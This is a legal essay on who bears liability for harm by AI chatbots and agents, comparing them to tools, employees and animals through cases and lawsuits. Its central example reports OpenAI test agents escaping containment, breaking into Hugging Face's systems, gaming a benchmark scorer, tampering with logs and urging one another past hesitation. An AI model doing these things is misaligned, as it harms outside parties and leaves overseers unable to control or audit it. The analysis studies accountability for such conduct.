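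Air Canada tested how far a company can distance itself from its own chatbot. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, and Air Canada refused the refund.

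In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

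The Moffatt decision doesn't bind other courts, and it gives the tool framing only limited support. An employer is liable for a clerk's careless misstatement, so Moffatt would also have won if Rivers had compared the chatbot to an employee. Rivers rejected the idea that the chatbot could itself bear the responsibility. Treating the chatbot as part of the website made its statement Air Canada's, but to hold the airline liable, Rivers also had to find that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

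### Why software escaped product liability

It can be hard to prove that a software company was careless, so injured people would often prefer to sue over a defective product. For decades, American courts mostly refused to treat software as a product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a 1998 summary of American product liability law that many courts follow, defines a product mainly as tangible property distributed commercially, and it excludes services. A business that commissions a program seems to be buying the programmers' services more than an object. Faulty software also tends to cause only financial loss, which product liability generally does not cover.

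Judges also worried about making people strictly liable for ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters had relied on an illustrated guide, eaten a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the contents of the book were not a product. It distinguished earlier cases that had allowed product claims over faulty aeronautical charts, comparing a chart to a compass, a technical instrument that pilots use without reflecting on its ideas. The court suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product.

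Later courts did not always follow the suggestion. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind a risk-scoring algorithm that New Jersey judges used when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. A man had allegedly murdered her son days after being released under that system. Another federal appeals court rejected her product liability claim, partly because the algorithm was not tangible and partly because it supplied information and recommendations.

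European law was similarly unclear. The product liability directive of 1985 covered "all movables" and electricity but did not mention software. In *VI v Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper's health tip that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader followed it and suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the advice was a service and that its inaccuracy did not make the printed newspaper defective.

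An AI agent does not clearly belong on either side of this line. It produces text, as the author of a mushroom guide does, but it can also send a payment or delete a file before anyone reads its output, which is closer to what a machine does.

### Garcia and the European directive

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida distinguished a chatbot app from the text it produced. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google, alleging among other things that the app did not verify users' ages and gave them no adequate way to exclude indecent content.

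In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss most of the case. She held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Under her distinction, a missing age check is clearly a defect in the app. A model's tendency to encourage a distressed teenager is harder to classify, because it is a feature of the software but appears only in words.

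The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her ruling is one trial judge's view of what a plaintiff may try to prove. Other claimants are pursuing similar cases, and Tech Observer reports that California courts have grouped multiple product liability claims over ChatGPT into one coordinated proceeding.

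The European Union used legislation to classify software as a product. Directive 2024/2853 covers software whether it runs on the buyer's device or the supplier's servers, and its recitals mention AI systems and treat their developers as manufacturers. The directive excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it does not treat pure information, such as the contents of an e-book, as a product.

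A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. If a manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes the defect. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that is excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity, if the claimant has shown that it is likely. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for defects that appeared after they released a product, but not if the defect comes from software updates under their control or from their failure to supply a necessary security update.

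According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. So an AI developer in Europe will gain little by arguing that nobody programmed the harmful act. It may still have a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence.

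These rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt them in national law. As of 5 December, the 1985 directive still governs everything on sale.

### OpenAI's agents as OpenAI's equipment

Product liability law is a poor fit for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In the United States it applies to commercial sellers and distributors, but OpenAI was testing experimental models internally and had not sold them to anyone. Hugging Face's known losses are exposed data, stolen credentials and repair costs, and none involve bodily injury. The EU's new product liability directive would not have helped Hugging Face even if the attack had happened in Europe a year later, because only natural persons can claim under it and it excludes data used for professional purposes.

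Even the defect would be hard to describe, because OpenAI had asked its models to break into software and they did it well. A claimant would have to argue either that the model was defective because it attacked something other than its assigned target, or that the test environment was defective because it failed to contain the model. Herbosch's proposal to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect might help with the first argument, if the claimant could link the agents' tendency to cheat to something in their training.

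The rule about users fits better, since OpenAI ran the agents for its own purposes. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, made a similar argument at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson said companies use human-like language about AI agents to shield themselves from liability for results they caused. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

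Ferguson's warning about language is fair, because a headline about a "rogue agent" does draw attention away from the company that ran it. But his example leaves out the difficult part of the case, which is that nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. When a tool does something its user did not ask for, liability depends on whether the user was careless or the tool was defective, and his example doesn't help answer either question.

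Calling AI a "tool" can also protect a company, as his own record shows. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing software could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that the agency should not punish the maker of a general-purpose tool just because others might use it to deceive. Under his chairmanship, the FTC cancelled the order against Rytr in 2025. His two positions are consistent because both place responsibility on the user, which in July 2026 was OpenAI. But a developer whose customer's agent broke into someone's servers could quote the Rytr dissent in its defence.

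Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* partly fills the gap in Ferguson's argument by listing what OpenAI did decide. The company developed a system with these capabilities, set the test's conditions and objectives, and left off safeguards meant to contain it. Each of these decisions could have been careless, even though none was a decision to attack Hugging Face.

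California's case against OpenAI also rests on the company's decisions. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta describes the models as "complex software" and the intrusion as "OpenAI's attack". He dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

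Bonta also alleges that the models behave unpredictably and often take deceptive or adversarial actions. The attack could still have been foreseeable, just as a person can foresee that a dog off its lead will chase something without knowing what. His strongest fact is OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How much this proves depends on when the losses occurred and how serious they were. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all of them.

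The state makes two legal claims, and neither requires a court to decide what kind of thing an AI agent is. The first is public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. Bonta argues that unsafe testing threatens every computer connected to the internet. OpenAI could answer that a break-in at one company is a private wrong, however serious. The second claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or misleading business practices. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it tested its models. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, repayment of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

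OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out has some basis, because other laboratories have disclosed similar incidents, but that reply is less useful as a defence to a charge of carelessness. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owner of two tugs that lost their barges in a storm pointed out that few tug operators carried radios to receive weather warnings. Judge Learned Hand answered that an entire industry can fall short of reasonable care.

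### The intent problem in hacking law

Civil negligence claims can succeed without proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack, but the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a hacking statute, punishes a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that, under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

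Under the tool framing, the biggest obstacle to punishing OpenAI is proving the necessary state of mind. If the agent is equipment, it has no intentions that count in law, so only the people behind it could have had that state of mind. No one at OpenAI directed or suggested the attack. A burglar who deliberately sends a drone through a window is guilty of burglary, but a hobbyist whose drone malfunctions and breaks the same window is not.

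Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the incident, the result "would read like a criminal indictment", complete with a confession. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) agrees that a human who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime.

The substitution is effective rhetoric, but it adds the intention that is missing from the original case. A jury can infer an employee's intention from what she did, and American courts can often attribute that intention to her employer. Ohm's exercise shows that the conduct was serious enough to be criminal if a person had chosen it, but it doesn't identify anyone who did.

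Ohm accepted this and argued that criminal statutes written for human offenders may not cover AI agents, because those statutes require intent. Leonard Bailey, who formerly led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, went further and told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the federal hacking statute as it now stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, disagreed about future cases. He argued that only the first company to suffer such an incident can say it did not know what its agents might do, and that after several incidents another company is at least "knowing".

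Kajunju's reply blurs the distinction between knowledge and recklessness, which criminal lawyers usually insist on. A person knows that something will happen if they are practically certain of it, and is reckless if they know only that it might happen and carry on without good reason. After more than 80 losses of control in tests, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing the risk. But most of those tests may have involved no outside victim, and the statute requires that access be gained "intentionally", not just recklessly.

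Ohm was more optimistic about civil law. Liu reports that he named negligence, product liability, and federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices as possible grounds for a claim. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he calls the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles to new situations. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product", a description that would support such claims. Still, Ohm expected years of confusing case law and wanted Congress to act first.

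He made two proposals on liability. One, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, was to amend the federal hacking statute so that people could sue developers and deployers when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. The statute already lets some victims sue, but only over a violation, so they face the same problem with intent. A new right to sue would help them only if Congress also changed the required state of mind. The other was strict liability for serious injury or death, and Liu's report also lists damage to critical infrastructure. That rule would probably not help Hugging Face, because the attack injured nobody and an AI-sharing platform is not obviously critical infrastructure.

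The gap in the hacking statute does not arise when a company intends its agent to enter a system. Wu's commentary describes a March 2026 order in which a federal court barred Perplexity from using its browser agent to help customers shop on Amazon. Perplexity had built the agent to visit sites like Amazon's, so the access was deliberate and the parties argued over whether it was authorised. Treating the agent as a tool works well here because it did what its maker designed it to do.

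### LASST v. OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, the day before Ohm testified, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face is not a party to it. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said his group sued because the obvious plaintiff was doing nothing.

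LASST argues first that the attack broke California's computer crime statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. OpenAI does not deny that its agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, so the disagreement will probably be over the word "knowingly".

*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegations that the agents knowingly accessed the systems and that OpenAI's staff caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The first allegation departs from the tool framing, because a tool knows nothing. It resembles the rule for employees, under which a court may attribute an employee's knowledge to the company. LASST would have to persuade a judge that this rule extends to software.

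The allegation about the staff is compatible with the tool framing, so the evidence for it matters more. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July, after agents had used it to reach the internet, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents quickly built a new message board. Wilful blindness usually means that someone suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI says instead that its leaders did not recognise the significance of the earlier incident. If a court believes this, the account supports a finding of negligence but not of knowledge.

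LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars a defendant who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This prevents OpenAI from using Air Canada's argument. But a plaintiff must first prove every element of a claim, and removing a defence does not prove knowledge. OpenAI can also point out that the law concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and that the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

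The same difficulty affects LASST's right to sue. Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can bring a civil claim under the computer crime statute. LASST therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice but requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet the requirement by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission, provided it did not do so in order to sue. OpenAI may reply that briefings on AI incidents are part of the ordinary work of a group like LASST.

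Private plaintiffs cannot recover damages under the Unfair Competition Law, so LASST instead asks for an injunction forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through AI agents. To show that the danger continues, it cites other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, such as one into Australian government websites. The word "knowingly" would limit the order, as it limits the statute. If agents escape from a test again without anyone at OpenAI realising, the company may not have violated the order.

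LASST also argues that OpenAI acted unfairly by disabling safeguards, giving agents tasks they could not solve as intended, and leaving others to bear the consequences. This argument avoids the problem because a court could accept it without finding that anyone knew about the attack as it happened. The tool framing suits it well, since the court would be judging how OpenAI ran its equipment.

### The supervision a tool needs

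Under product liability law, most supervision happens before an accident. A manufacturer tests a machine, fits guards to it, warns of the remaining dangers and sells it with the safest settings on. American courts often decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury at acceptable cost. An AI developer following this model would test its agents for attempts to leave their assigned task, tell deployers about known failures, and give each agent only the access its task requires.

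Safe defaults were the weak point in July because OpenAI ran its tests without the usual filters against high-risk hacking. An engineer may have a good reason to remove the guard from a saw, but would be expected to take other precautions, such as locking the workshop. On this view, a company that tests an agent without filters needs a stronger barrier between the agent and the internet, and a reliable way to shut the agent down.

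The tool framing provides less guidance on delegation. People use tools rather than delegate to them, so under this framing whoever uses an AI agent remains responsible for the whole task and cannot claim that the agent exceeded its authority. The agent's permissions are settings, and an agent that assigns work to another agent is like one machine feeding the next. This keeps responsibility simple, but it doesn't help a manager decide how much discretion to allow the agent.

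Records matter more with AI agents than with most tools, because investigators cannot find out what happened by inspecting the equipment afterwards. Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need unalterable logs showing who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits the company enforced. At the Senate hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that OpenAI's agents had tried to interfere with logs to hide how they completed their tasks. A company that treats its agents as tools therefore has to keep the records where the agents cannot change them.

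## AI as an employee

People who compare an AI agent to an employee usually want the company that runs it to be vicariously liable, as a courier firm is when its driver carelessly causes an accident. That would help claimants who lose when the agent is treated as a tool because they cannot show that the user was careless or the product was defective.

### How an employer becomes liable

The rule's American name, respondeat superior, is Latin for "let the master answer". The claimant must prove that the wrongdoer was an employee and committed a tort while acting within the scope of his employment.

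Courts decide who is an employee mainly by looking at whether the hirer controls the manner of the work and not only its result, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the test. A courier firm that sets its driver's hours and route employs him. A family that pays a removal company to move a piano leaves the method to the company, so the company is an independent contractor. If the movers drop the piano on a passer-by, the family generally does not have to pay. Courts make some exceptions for dangerous activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, a mill owner was liable when his reservoir burst, although independent contractors had built it.

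The employee must also have done something wrong, so the firm pays nothing if a careful driver hits a cyclist who swerved in front of him.

Scope of employment is often the hardest element to settle. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of American law, covers work that the employer assigned and other conduct under the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. In the English case *Joel v Morison* (1834), a cart knocked down a pedestrian in a part of London where its owner said the driver had no business to be. The judge told the jury that the owner was liable if the driver had made a detour while on his employer's business, but not if he was "going on a frolic of his own". The jury awarded the pedestrian £30.

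Disobeying an instruction does not by itself put an employee on a "frolic", meaning outside the course of employment. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus, which overturned. His employer had told him in writing not to obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay because he was doing his job, though in a forbidden way.

Some American courts give less weight to the employee's purpose. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship opened the valves of its dry dock, damaging the ship and the dock. His act did not serve the Coast Guard, but a federal appeals court held the government liable because damage by crew members was a characteristic risk of keeping a ship in dock. California courts similarly consider whether the harm was a typical risk of the employer's business.

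An employer may also be directly liable for its own carelessness in hiring, training or supervising someone. Suppose the courier firm hired a driver without checking his record of violence, and he attacked a customer. The firm could be liable even if the attack had nothing to do with his job, but the customer would have to prove that the firm was careless.

### Lior's proposal

In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) argues that courts should apply respondeat superior to AI. An AI system has no money, so an injured person can recover only from the people behind it. Lior calls the responsible person or company the principal, because employment is one kind of legal principal-agent relationship. The principal can train and monitor the system and buy insurance, whereas the people the system might injure can do little to protect themselves.

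Her economic argument concerns how often companies use AI as well as how carefully. A company that is liable only for negligence pays nothing for accidents that happen even though it took reasonable care, so it has no financial reason to run a risky system less often. An employer also pays for those accidents if they result from an employee's wrong, so it has to weigh their cost against the benefits of the activity.

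Lior admits that there is "something inherently false" about treating AI systems as servants. She values the comparison mainly because it leads to strict liability. She acknowledges that strict liability could be enacted without comparing AI to anything, but argues that analogies give judges who are not technical experts a familiar way to reason. That is a better reason for a court to use the comparison than for a legislature, which can write a new rule in plain words.

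Lior considers two tests for identifying the principal. Under the first, which she draws from Israeli agency law, the principal is whoever sent the system on the task that caused the harm. Under the second, which she associates with American law, it is whoever had the greatest capacity to monitor, supervise and guide the system. She prefers the second test because an AI system typically provides a continuing service instead of carrying out a single task. She would apply it case by case, because a statute that always named the same party would ignore differences in who had control.

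One of Lior's examples is a security robot that runs over an infant in a mall's car park. If the mall owns the robot, chooses its patrol route and can monitor it remotely, the mall is probably the principal. If the designer knew about the malfunction and failed to update the software, the designer is a principal too. She would make joint principals jointly and severally liable, so the child's family could recover the full amount from either company, and the two companies would divide the cost between them.

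*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) calls vicarious liability an "awkward fit" for AI, because a company may not have enough control over a system whose actions are autonomous and possibly unforeseeable. But the traditional test concerns the employer's right to control the work. A hospital can be liable for a surgeon it employs even though it cannot predict or direct every movement of the surgeon's hand. Courts applying Lior's test would likewise need to consider what the company could have controlled, because otherwise a company could reduce its liability by supervising its AI less.

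Lior also claims that an AI system cannot go on a frolic because, unlike a human employee, it has no private life or interests and exists only to serve. Its typical fault, she argues, is "excessive loyalty" to its task. If she is right, whoever is the principal is always liable and the scope requirement disappears. The agents that attacked Hugging Face make her claim harder to accept.

### Can software commit a wrong?

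The main objection to applying the employer's rule to AI agents is that it makes an employer liable for an employee's tort, and a tort requires a breach of legal duty, such as a driver's duty of care to cyclists. AI systems have no such duties because in tort law they remain "objects incapable of legal responsibility", as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) puts it. An AI agent therefore cannot commit a tort for which its employer would be liable.

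Lior partly concedes the point. She writes that the human principal would be "primarily liable", not vicariously liable, because nobody else can be liable. She notes that this distinction makes no difference to the injured person but can affect whether an insurance policy covers the claim. The distinction also weakens the argument for using the employer's rule. If the company is liable in its own right and without fault, that is strict liability, and a court would need some other authority for imposing it.

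A defender of the employer's rule could point out that an employer is sometimes liable when the employee is not. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Company* (1928), a man driving for his employer carelessly injured his own wife. New York law did not let a wife sue her husband, but the state's highest court allowed her claim against the employer. The case is only a partial precedent for AI agents, because the husband had breached his duty to drive carefully and was merely immune from her suit, whereas an AI agent has no duty to breach.

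Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI advocates "law-following AI", meaning AI agents that developers design to refuse to act illegally, even when their principals want them to. The proposal depends on AI agents being able to act illegally, but O'Keefe and a co-author write that, at present, telling AI to follow the law is "a bit like saying 'cows should follow the law'". They would therefore make AI agents legal actors with duties but not necessarily rights, so that a court could find that an AI agent had broken the law in the same sense as a person.

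O'Keefe contrasts these actual duties with fictional ones. Under the fictional approach, an AI agent "breaks the law" if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. Lawyers already reason this way about people with immunity. The King of England may be immune from prosecution, but lawyers can still work out whether his conduct would otherwise be a crime. The proposal described earlier, which would let claimants reach a jury when a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional tort, also relies on this kind of comparison.

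O'Keefe prefers actual duties, partly because some things AI agents do have no human equivalent. An agent may be able to copy itself, delegate work to the copies, or erase its own memory, and a jury would struggle to imagine a person doing the same. The fictional approach also cannot handle laws written only for AI agents, because no human could break a statute that required, for example, every AI agent to identify itself as software.

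The last reason is that actual duties would supply the tort missing from respondeat superior claims without any further change in the law. O'Keefe accepts that courts could use the fictional approach here too, but considers actual duties simpler than adding a separate fiction for employers' liability. That argument is weak if employer liability is the only aim, since giving legal duties to software is a much larger change than a clause that makes a deployer pay when its AI agent does something that would be a tort if an employee did it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, observes that AI agents' behaviour either complies with the law or violates it, whatever their legal status. A court can often determine which is the case without deciding that the software owes anyone a duty.

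The fiction works well for a break-in, because a person who used someone else's leaked credentials to enter a company's servers would plainly be doing wrong. It is harder to apply to carelessness, because a judge would have to decide whether to compare an AI agent that can check a thousand documents in a minute with a reasonable person or a reasonable AI agent. Giving AI agents actual duties would not avoid this problem, because a duty of care still needs a standard.

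### Tool use, collaborative planning and drift

Lior would treat nearly every AI system like an employee. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts instead classify the particular step that caused harm, using the log of what the user and the AI agent did. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people act together by fitting their plans to each other's. Yao uses the theory to find where the agent departed from what the person had authorised, without claiming that the agent shares the person's intentions.

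Yao distinguishes three types of interaction:

- In pure tool use, a person controls each step, as with a calculator. Ordinary product liability applies.
- In collaborative planning, the person usually sets a goal and the AI agent chooses the means. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. The roles can also be reversed, as when a lawyer relies on cases that a chatbot has invented, and then the rules on professional negligence apply.
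- In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the person's goal with another. Yao treats this as a frolic, which ends the user's liability and makes the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

To classify a harmful step, a court would check the log to see whether a human set a goal, whether a chain of subgoals or actions links that goal to the harm, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk action without asking for confirmation. An unauthorised step can still count as collaborative planning if it was a means to the user's goal.

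Yao works through a case that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a corporate sponsorship deal that would cost Heyneman 24,000 Swiss francs, roughly $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

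Yao classifies this as collaborative planning, since the sponsorship was a means of getting Heyneman to Davos. Heyneman set the goal but did not control or approve the method, so Yao would not automatically hold him responsible. The developer, the deployer or the provider of the agent's tools may be liable if the system had no spending cap and did not require him to confirm large commitments. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to spend, he would share the fault. Yao's analysis concerns tort. Whether the sponsorship contract bound Heyneman is a separate question about the agent's authority to act for him.

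The contractor comparison is a better fit for a consumer who cannot see how an agent works than for a business that can configure one. It also creates a bad incentive, because users who leave the method entirely to the agent look more like a contractor's customer than an employer. Yao limits this problem by counting it against users if they knowingly grant an agent broad autonomy, but a company could still benefit from knowing little about what its agents do.

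The framework also depends on records that a likely defendant controls. Yao would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design and shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. However, the company may not have caused a gap, since OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs themselves.

### Was the attack part of the job?

If OpenAI's agents were employees, their job was to hack the software in the ExploitGym test, not Hugging Face. OpenAI describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". One agent wrote in its reasoning that the group was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", then added, "Yet goal solution."

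*Limpus* supports treating the attack as within the scope of employment, because an employer cannot escape liability just by prohibiting the method. The bus driver's employer had forbidden him to obstruct other buses, much as OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet. The agents were also still pursuing their tasks, at least at first. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

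OpenAI's best reply is that the agents were trying to cheat, which would have ruined its measurement of what its models could do. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents found a universal way of cheating within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. On this view, they resembled a trainee locksmith who is told to practise on a safe in the workshop but burgles the examiner's office to learn how to fake a pass.

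Unlike the locksmith, who wants the certificate for himself, the agents had no career outside the test. They pursued a high score because OpenAI had trained them to. Bank staff who open accounts without customers' permission to meet a sales target also defeat the purpose of the target, but the bank would struggle to argue that they were acting outside their jobs. Lior's "excessive loyalty" describes the agents' persistence well enough, though they were loyal to the scorer and not to OpenAI's reason for running the test.

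Some agents strayed further from their assignments. One wrote that the group had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary", and OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered access and credentials for the group. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. An employee who abandons his work to help with a colleague's private scheme is close to being on a frolic.

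Yao's method could therefore produce different answers for different agents. An agent that broke in to get its answer accepted was using an unauthorised means to its assigned goal, while one that had dropped its task to serve the group had drifted. Under California's risk test, a court might not need to distinguish between them, because an attack on the wrong computers is a typical danger of testing software built to attack computers. In California at least, the stronger argument is therefore that the whole attack was within the scope of the agents' employment.

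If a court agreed and treated the break-in as a tort, OpenAI would have to compensate Hugging Face even without proof that OpenAI's staff were careless. Lotz quotes the nonprofit suing OpenAI as similarly arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents".

If a court found that the agents were on a frolic, Hugging Face would again bear the loss. A human employee on a frolic is personally liable, but the agents have no money to pay damages. To recover from OpenAI, Hugging Face would have to show that the company itself was careless, for instance in how it supervised the agents. The California Attorney General already alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the test environment.

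Yao's version of the frolic rule would shift liability to the developer. If a customer had been running the agents, the loss would pass from the customer to OpenAI. But OpenAI both developed and ran these agents, so the change would only replace the employer's rule with product liability, which fits this incident badly.

Comparing the agents to independent contractors would also favour OpenAI at first, since a customer is generally not liable for a contractor's methods. But OpenAI built the test environment, set the agents' permissions and could stop the runs, so it had much more control than a customer has over a contractor. A court might also apply an exception for dangerous work. Yao would in any case place responsibility on the company that gave the agents their capabilities and failed to constrain them.

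### Which likenesses the rule needs

Fear of dismissal gives an employee a reason to follow instructions. Kolt doubts that comparable sanctions, such as disabling an AI agent or confiscating its assets, would deter it, because its motivations may differ greatly from a person's. Developers may also be reluctant to build in sanctions that cost them business. Respondeat superior can work without the employee's fear because it puts financial pressure on the employer, who must be able to change or stop the work. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights (the numerical parameters) of the model mainly responsible and delayed some training runs, steps that did not depend on deterring the model.

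The frolic exception depends on the employee being separately responsible. Releasing the employer is easier when the injured person can still sue the employee, even if the employee is poor. An AI agent cannot be sued, so a legislature that adopted the employer's rule for AI agents would have good reason to narrow the exception or to make the developer liable whenever the exception applied.

Most employees also work for one employer at a time, but a single AI model can serve thousands of companies at once. Courts faced a smaller version of this problem in *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), where a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver injured a man. The House of Lords held the harbour authority liable because it had kept control over how the driver worked the crane. The rule can apply without an exclusive employer,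 but courts must identify who was in control when the harm happened, which Lior's capacity test is meant to help them do.

People are also hard to copy, so an employer can normally tell its workers apart. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by Yonathan Arbel and colleagues, treats identifying AI agents as essential to governing them and proposes that people deploy them through special companies called A-corps. The proposal would help most when nobody knows whose agent caused the harm. Once the employer is known, the injured person often does not need to identify which worker was at fault. In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), an English court held a hospital liable for injuring a patient's hand even though the patient could not show which staff member had been careless. Hugging Face would likewise not have to tell the 700 agents apart, since all of them were OpenAI's.

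The fact that AI agents can be copied has more effect on a claim for careless supervision. A company that catches one AI agent cheating has learned something about every copy of the same model, whereas a courier firm that catches one driver stealing learns little about its other drivers. The company will therefore find it harder to say it had no reason to check the other copies.

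## AI as an animal

A dog cannot commit a tort, but its owner may have to pay when it bites someone. This is the main appeal of comparing AI agents to animals for lawyers who doubt that software can do wrong. An employer is liable only for an employee's wrongs, whereas an animal's keeper, the person legally responsible for it, is liable for harm it causes even though the animal is not at fault. Animals also often do things that nobody told them to do, so the comparison suits uninstructed behaviour by AI agents, which the tool framing handles badly.

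### From robots to AI agents

Researchers first applied the comparison to robots. In 2009, Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed a framework they called "Robots as Animals". The legal scholar John Danaher illustrates the idea in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are robots like animals?* (2019) with a horse that escapes its owner and runs wild through a farmers' market. Even the best trainer cannot control a horse all the time, but that does not excuse the owner. The three researchers wanted the same for robots, and wrote that an owner should be liable "for the negligent supervision of that machine". On this wording, an owner who had supervised the robot carefully would not be liable. In a 2010 follow-up paper, the group distinguished dangerous robots from safe ones and suggested bans or restrictions on the dangerous ones, like those on dangerous dogs.

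Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a broader aim in *The New Breed* (2021). Grommé, Odendaal and ten Berge (2023), who reviewed the book, describe it as developing an ethics of responsibility for robots from the history of people's relations with animals. That history includes a cautionary example from the 15th century, when people put animals on trial and even appointed lawyers for them. InsideHook reports that Darling sees signs of this thinking in recent papers about holding robots accountable for crimes. People stopped prosecuting animals because animals cannot carry human responsibility, and she argues that robots can't either. Her purpose required only that some human remain responsible, whether or not that person had been careless.

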